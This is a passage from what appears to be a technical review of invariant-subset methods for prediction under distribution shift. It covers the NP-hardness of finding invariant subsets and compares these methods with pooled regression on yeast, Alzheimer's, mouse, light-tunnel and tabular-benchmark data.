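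Least squares treats a large offset as noise, so with training offsets of ±10, the pooled regression's risk at c = 10 is about 0.50, the same as for {X1, X3}. In that case, a test that wrongly accepts the full set does no harm, and no test or search is needed.

The corollary also requires that each source of shifts acts directly on only one feature and that its effects along different paths do not cancel. The cancelling offsets break the first condition because the same disturbance affects both X2 and X3 directly. The pooled weights then stay at 1/3 however large the offsets become.

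The result concerns the limit of strong disturbances, and how strong they need to be depends on the future shifts. With training offsets of ±10, the pooled regression is better than {X1, X3} for future offsets up to about 14 and worse beyond that. If researchers can design their training environments, for instance by deliberately miscalibrating an instrument, large separate disturbances help more than additional records under mild ones. With data from routine operation they usually don't have that choice, and Pfister and colleagues note that many applications may have too little variation for pooled regression to be safe.

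### Finding an invariant subset is computationally hard

Finding invariant subsets is computationally hard in general, even when the training distributions are known exactly. Gu and colleagues prove that, given the exact covariances of the features and the target in two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset of features has the same non-zero linear weights in both. An algorithm that always answered this question in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features) would also give polynomial-time solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

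The proof translates a standard NP-hard problem, 3SAT, into a search for an invariant subset. 3SAT asks whether one can assign true or false to a list of variables so that every clause holds, where each clause is a statement of the form "a or b or c". The translation works as follows:

1. A clause with three parts can hold in seven ways, so each clause gets seven features, one for each way.
2. One extra feature completes the set, so a formula with k clauses gives 7k + 1 features.
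3. The covariances in the first environment force the weights of any invariant subset to be 1.
4. The covariances in the second environment are such that an invariant subset must contain the extra feature and exactly one feature per clause, with no contradictions between the choices.

Each invariant subset then corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula. Five clauses already give 36 features and about 69 billion subsets.

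The problem remains hard even if at most one subset is invariant and the identification condition holds, so the difficulty does not come from choosing among several invariant subsets. It also remains hard with sparse covariances, with stricter definitions of invariance and with large differences between the environments for every subset that is not invariant. Gu and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximate solution with relative squared error below 1/(20d), where d is the number of features, assuming, as is widely believed, that NP-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. A refined construction also rules out error guarantees that shrink much more slowly as d grows. In the worst case, checking every small subset gives no information about whether a larger invariant one exists.

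These results concern the hardest cases, and a real data set may be much easier. They explain why greedy searches and screening come without a guarantee of finding an invariant subset, and why the equivalence-class search of Liu and colleagues is fast only on certain graphs. In ordinary sparse regression, relaxations such as the Lasso give reasonable predictions even when they select the wrong features. Gu and colleagues show that relaxations do not generally provide this fallback when the goal is to find an invariant subset.

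They propose a compromise that replaces the search with a penalty. Their estimator minimizes the pooled squared error plus

γ · Σ_j w_j·|β_j|,

where β_j is the weight of feature j, and w_j measures how much predictions that use this feature vary between environments. With γ = 0 it is the pooled regression, and as γ grows it moves continuously towards the invariant predictor, provided certain conditions hold. A second parameter limits the computation spent on the penalties. At its lowest setting, each w_j depends only on how much the slope of Y on that one feature varies. This is enough to recover the invariant predictor if its features are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Higher settings need weaker assumptions and more computation, up to the cost of a full search.

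The version that needs the least computation would not help in the running example. The slope of Y on X2 alone is the same at both sites, and only the intercept differs, so X2 gets no penalty and the estimator reduces to the pooled regression.

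## Results on real data

Few of the selection rules have results on real data, which are a harder test than simulations. A simulation can include exactly the shifts that a method is built for, but with real data nobody knows the true graph or which features are mutable. The usual baseline is pooled regression on all the features, which is hard to beat when the environments differ little.

### Subset search against pooled regression

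Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested the most-predictive rule on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. The data contain 160 records of ordinary yeast and 1,479 records of yeast with one known gene deleted. The aim was to predict the activity of one gene from the others after a deletion that does not occur in the training data. For each target gene, the procedure was as follows:

1. Use the Lasso to pick ten features from the other 6,169 genes.
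2. Hold out one record in which the deleted gene is one of these ten.
3. Treat the 160 ordinary records as one training environment and the remaining 1,478 deletions as the other.
4. Search the 1,024 subsets of the ten features, and predict the target in the held-out record.

The target genes fell into two groups. In 39 problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target. In 269 others, it was strongly correlated with the target but did not cause it.

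In the first group, pooled regression did well because a cause remains a good predictor after someone intervenes on it. In the second group, it did badly, while predicting the mean worked comparatively well because the target hardly reacts to the deletion of a gene that does not influence it. The most-predictive rule gave reasonable predictions in both groups, about as good as those of a regression with causal knowledge, which used all ten features in the first group and left out the deleted gene in the second. For the second group, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also counted how often one method's squared error was more than τ times the other's. Pooled regression had more of these large failures at every τ.

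The test is demanding because the held-out record is the only one in which that gene is deleted, so the training data contain no direct disturbance of it. The search can reject the gene only if other deletions, such as those of genes that influence it, have changed its relation to the target.

However, the selection of problems favours the method. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues picked the second group for its strong correlations, and pooled regression relies most on the deleted gene in these cases. The sizes of the two groups do not indicate how common each case is, so the experiment does not show which method has the lower average error over all deletions. Each prediction is also compared with a single noisy measurement.

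They also tried the rule on the School data set, a standard benchmark of pupils' exam results, where it did no better or worse than pooled regression. They suspect that the environments in this data set do not differ much. They mention this result only in their conclusion, without numbers.

Liu and colleagues, who did not develop the rule, provide a more informative comparison. They ran it as one of nine baselines on two real data sets. The first comes from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study that collects brain scans. The target is a patient's score on the Functional Activities Questionnaire, which measures how severely the disease affects daily life. The features are the volumes of 22 brain regions, plus demographic and genetic information. The environments are seven age groups covering 757 patients, from under 60 (27 patients) to over 85 (42 patients).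 Liu and colleagues trained on four randomly chosen groups, tested on the other three, and did this three times.

The second data set contains blood-cell counts from ordinary mice and from mice with one of 13 genes knocked out, and the task is to predict one type of count from five others. Magliacane and colleagues had used the same data. Liu and colleagues trained on the ordinary mice and five random knockouts, tested on the remaining knockouts, and repeated this 45 times.

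The table gives the largest mean squared error over the test environments, averaged over the repetitions, for six of the ten methods.

| Method | Alzheimer's patients | Mouse blood counts |
|---|---|---|
| All features, ignoring environments | 1.399 | 1.227 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.176 | 1.291 |
| Most predictive invariant subset | 1.165 | 1.253 |
| Anchor regression | 1.138 | 1.127 |
| Surgery predictor, chosen by held-out loss | 1.069 | 1.071 |
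| Surgery predictor, chosen by estimated worst-case risk | 0.890 | 0.952 |

The search clearly helped on the Alzheimer's data, where the most predictive invariant subset had a 17% lower error than regression on all features. On the mouse data, its error was 2% higher, well within the variation between repetitions.

Even in that case, it was only about 1% better than invariant causal prediction, which often returns few features or none. Part of the gain over pooled regression may therefore come from using fewer features rather than from finding the right ones. Liu and colleagues also checked invariance with Levene's test, which misses differences in the average residual. A test that also compares averages might have led to a better choice.

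### Causal features against all features

The strongest evidence against restricting the features comes from a benchmark by Nastl and Hardt (2024), *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* It covers 16 prediction problems on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, with several environments in each data set. For every problem, they used background knowledge, rather than a search for invariant subsets, to select the features that causally influence the target. They then compared the accuracy of models trained on those features and models trained on all the features, both in the training environments and in new ones.

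In every problem, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only the causal features, both in the training environments and in new ones. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models in a new environment. Methods designed to learn invariant relations did no better than standard models trained on the same causal features. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better than the hand-picked ones.

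The running example makes this result less surprising. In that example, the causal parent alone has a risk of 1, and the pooled regression is better until the offset of X2 exceeds four times the standard deviation of the noise. The benchmark suggests that shifts between, say, regions or years are usually smaller than that. Incomplete data can also explain why the causal models lost as much accuracy as the others, since even the causal parents may not be an invariant subset when common causes are unrecorded.

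The benchmark tested features that experts had chosen as causes, not the rules that this reference compares, which may keep a stable effect such as X3. In the running example, adding X3 to X1 halves the risk, and pooled regression becomes worse at an offset of about 1.87 instead of 4. Nastl and Hardt's results therefore count strongly against using only the known causes when shifts are ordinary, and less strongly against the most predictive invariant subset or the stable blanket. They still show that an analyst who leaves out predictive features needs a specific reason to expect a large shift in them.

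Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the mouse data, where invariant causal prediction had a 5% higher error than regression on all the features. On the Alzheimer's data, its error was 16% lower. Their errors, unlike the benchmark's, are for the worst test environment, a measure that tends to favour cautious methods.

### Held-out loss against estimated worst-case risk

Liu and colleagues compare the two rules for choosing among surgery predictors in the last two rows of their results. Choosing by estimated worst-case risk gave an error 17% lower than the other rule on the Alzheimer's data and 11% lower on the mouse data.

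For the Alzheimer's data, Liu and colleagues first learned a causal graph. In it, the disease affects the hippocampus and the medial temporal lobe before spreading to other regions, which agrees with earlier medical studies. The mutable features are the hippocampus, the caudate and the pallidum. The questionnaire score has an arrow to the medial temporal lobe, which is also a descendant of a mutable child. This violates the condition under which using all the stable features is best, so the method has to compare subsets.

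Estimated worst-case risk selected six brain regions, while held-out loss selected seven regions and the patient's gender. Four regions were in both sets. Liu and colleagues also ranked the candidate subsets by each criterion. The largest test error tended to rise with estimated worst-case risk. It tended to fall as held-out loss rose, so the subsets with the lowest held-out loss tended to do worst on new age groups. Training on one subset per equivalence class took 42 hours, compared with an estimated 6.4 years for all subsets.

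There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- Three random splits are few, and the error of both rules varied by about 0.1 between them, against a difference of 0.18.
- Small groups can dominate the largest error. A random choice of three test groups includes the group of 27 patients or the group of 42 in 71% of cases. With normally distributed errors, the mean squared error of 27 patients has a standard error of about 27% of its value.
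- Liu and colleagues wrote the baseline themselves, because no official code for the surgery predictor existed. They set aside two or three training environments to measure the held-out loss. With four age groups for training, that leaves only one or two for fitting.
- The method assumes that the equation for the questionnaire score is the same at every age. Someone's ability to shop or pay bills may decline with age for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's disease.

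The gains on real data are within the range of those in Liu and colleagues' simulations. The worst-case rule was 2% better than held-out loss in their main simulation when the graphical condition failed, and between 4% and 31% better on four other simulated graphs. They used their own version of the baseline throughout, so any weakness in it would affect all of these figures.

In the mouse data, the error of the worst-case rule had a standard deviation of 0.017 across the test knockouts, while that of the other nine methods was between 0.24 and 0.32. There are only about ten mice per knockout, so even if a predictor had exactly the same risk for every knockout, its measured error would vary by several tenths from one knockout to the next. The spread of the other methods is about what one would expect from such small groups, and 0.017 is far below it. Other researchers would need to replicate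 the result to establish how much of the method's advantage is real.

### Shifts chosen by someone who reacts to the predictor

Kühne and colleagues used a light tunnel to test a shift that an opponent chooses after seeing the predictor. The tunnel is a physical device that researchers control remotely through software. It contains a light source with adjustable red, green and blue levels, and sensors for infrared and visible light at three positions. The target is a binary variable computed from the first infrared sensor's reading. The features are the light settings and the readings of the sensors at the second and third positions.

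The follower can tamper with the two sensors at the third position and wants the average prediction to be as low as possible. It chooses from 49 environments after drawing 500 records of the features from each one it considers. A bound b between 0 and 1 limits the choice to the environments closest to a reference environment, with b = 0.1 allowing five and b = 1 allowing all 49. Kühne and colleagues then measured the squared error on 500 new records from the environment the follower chose.

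They compared four predictors:

- One used all the features.
- One used only the light settings, which form the stable blanket in the graph that the device's documentation suggests.
- One used the light settings and both sensors at the second position.
- Stabilized classification chose its own features from three training environments, without a graph.

The follower could noticeably lower its average prediction only for the predictor with all the features, which also had the highest error when b was large. The other predictors behaved as the theory predicts for invariant subsets, because tampering with the sensors at the third position does not change the target.

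The predictor based on the documented graph was stable but less accurate than it could have been, even in the reference environment. That graph implies that the sensors are independent of one another once the light settings are known. Tests rejected this in most of the training environments. Kühne and colleagues suspect that something unrecorded, such as background light, affects all the sensors. With this hidden cause in the graph, the stable blanket also includes the two sensors at the second position.

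Stabilized classification found the same set, which was the only subset to pass both the stability and predictiveness cutoffs, so the method's error was identical to the third predictor's. The two tied for the lowest error at every bound of at least 0.1. Relying on the documented graph would have left out two useful sensors that a search on three environments included.

A strength of the experiment is that the shifts are physical and the follower can pick the most harmful one for its purpose. But the agreement with the corrected graph is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Kühne and colleagues proposed the hidden cause based on dependences in the training data, which the search also used. Since only one subset passed, the average contained a single predictor, and the most-predictive rule would have made the same choice given the same tests. The result therefore supports searching for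 invariant subsets but does not test averaging. The follower tampered only with sensors that the training environments affect in the graph. If it could have disturbed a sensor at the second position, the chosen predictor would have been unprotected.

Credit scoring provides a real estimate of how much accuracy is lost by leaving out a feature that people can manipulate. According to a study by Brevoort and colleagues, cited by Kühne and colleagues, excluding authorized-user accounts left the score's overall accuracy statistically unchanged but significantly reduced accuracy for applicants with at most two accounts of their own. FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude these accounts, but kept them with a lower weight after warnings that exclusion might violate lending rules. The average loss can therefore be small even when the loss is large for people about whom the other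 features provide little information.

### Finding related genes in the mouse liver

In their main application of stabilized regression, Pfister and colleagues looked for genes that work together and checked the results against known biological pathways, rather than testing prediction. They had 315 liver samples with measurements of 3,939 proteins, and they used the two diets as the environments.

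In their main example, the target is the protein level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol. A public database lists 25 genes in this pathway, and the data include 16 of them, counting Hmgcs1. The analysis had three steps:

1. Run stabilized regression on 50 screened proteins, with the Chow test as the stability test.
2. Repeat this on many random subsamples of the mice, and record how often each protein gets a positive score. This technique, stability selection, allows a cutoff at which one expects at most one false selection.
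3. Plot each protein's selection frequency as a stable predictor against its frequency as an unstable one, where unstable means that it scores higher without the stability cutoff.

Pfister and colleagues labelled 19 genes in the resulting plot. Ten of them belong to the cholesterol pathway, whereas 19 randomly chosen proteins would include about 0.07 genes from it on average. Three others belong to neighbouring pathways, three have a plausible link to cholesterol, and three have no clear relation to it. One of these last three, Nnt, turns up in many studies of these mice because the population carries a major variant of the gene.

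A simple correlation would also find many of these genes, so Pfister and colleagues compared several methods on seven pathways, including those for the ribosome, the proteasome and the citric acid cycle. They used each gene in a pathway as the target in turn and counted how many other members each method selected before making ten false selections. They did this with both protein levels and mRNA levels, which measure how actively a cell reads each gene. Stabilized regression did at least as well as the other methods in most cases, and often better. It was clearly ahead for the ribosome on mRNA data.

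The advantage was smaller on protein data, where ranking genes by plain correlation often did very well. Pfister and colleagues think this is because proteins are closer to the biological processes. The cholesterol example uses protein data, so it is not good evidence that finding these genes requires stabilized regression.

The method's contribution is its division of genes into stable and unstable, which the pathway lists cannot confirm. They record which genes work together, not whether a relation is the same under both diets. Checking the division would require mice on a third diet, or an experiment that changes one of the genes. The study also included only pathways in which at least one competing method could recover a reasonable share of the genes. It is evidence that stabilized regression can rank relevant features highly with many candidates and few records, but it had no held-out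 environment, so it does not show how well the predictor would work in a new one.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Environments | Features | Selection rule | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast genes, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues | 2 for training, single deletions for testing | 10 genes, screened from 6,169 | Most predictive invariant subset | Pooled regression | Fewer large errors when the deleted gene is not a cause; reasonable when it is |
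| School exams, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues | Not described | Not described | Most predictive invariant subset | Pooled regression | No difference |
| Alzheimer's patients, Liu and colleagues | 4 age groups for training, 3 for testing | 22 brain regions, demographic and genetic data | Lowest estimated worst-case risk | Held-out loss; pooled regression | Largest error 0.890, against 1.069 and 1.399 |
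| Mouse blood counts, Liu and colleagues | 6 for training, the other knockouts for testing | 5 cell counts | Lowest estimated worst-case risk | Held-out loss; pooled regression | Largest error 0.952, against 1.071 and 1.227 |
| Light tunnel, Kühne and colleagues | 3 for training, up to 49 for the follower | Light settings and 4 sensor readings | Stabilized classification | All features; documented graph | Tied for lowest error at bounds of 0.1 and above |
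| Mouse liver, Pfister and colleagues | 2 diets, none held out | 50 proteins, screened from 3,938 | Stabilized regression | Correlation, Lasso and others | Often better at recovering known genes, less so on protein data; no test of prediction |
| Tabular benchmark, Nastl and Hardt | Several in each of 16 problems | Causes chosen from background knowledge | None (no subset search) | All features | All features more accurate in old and new environments |
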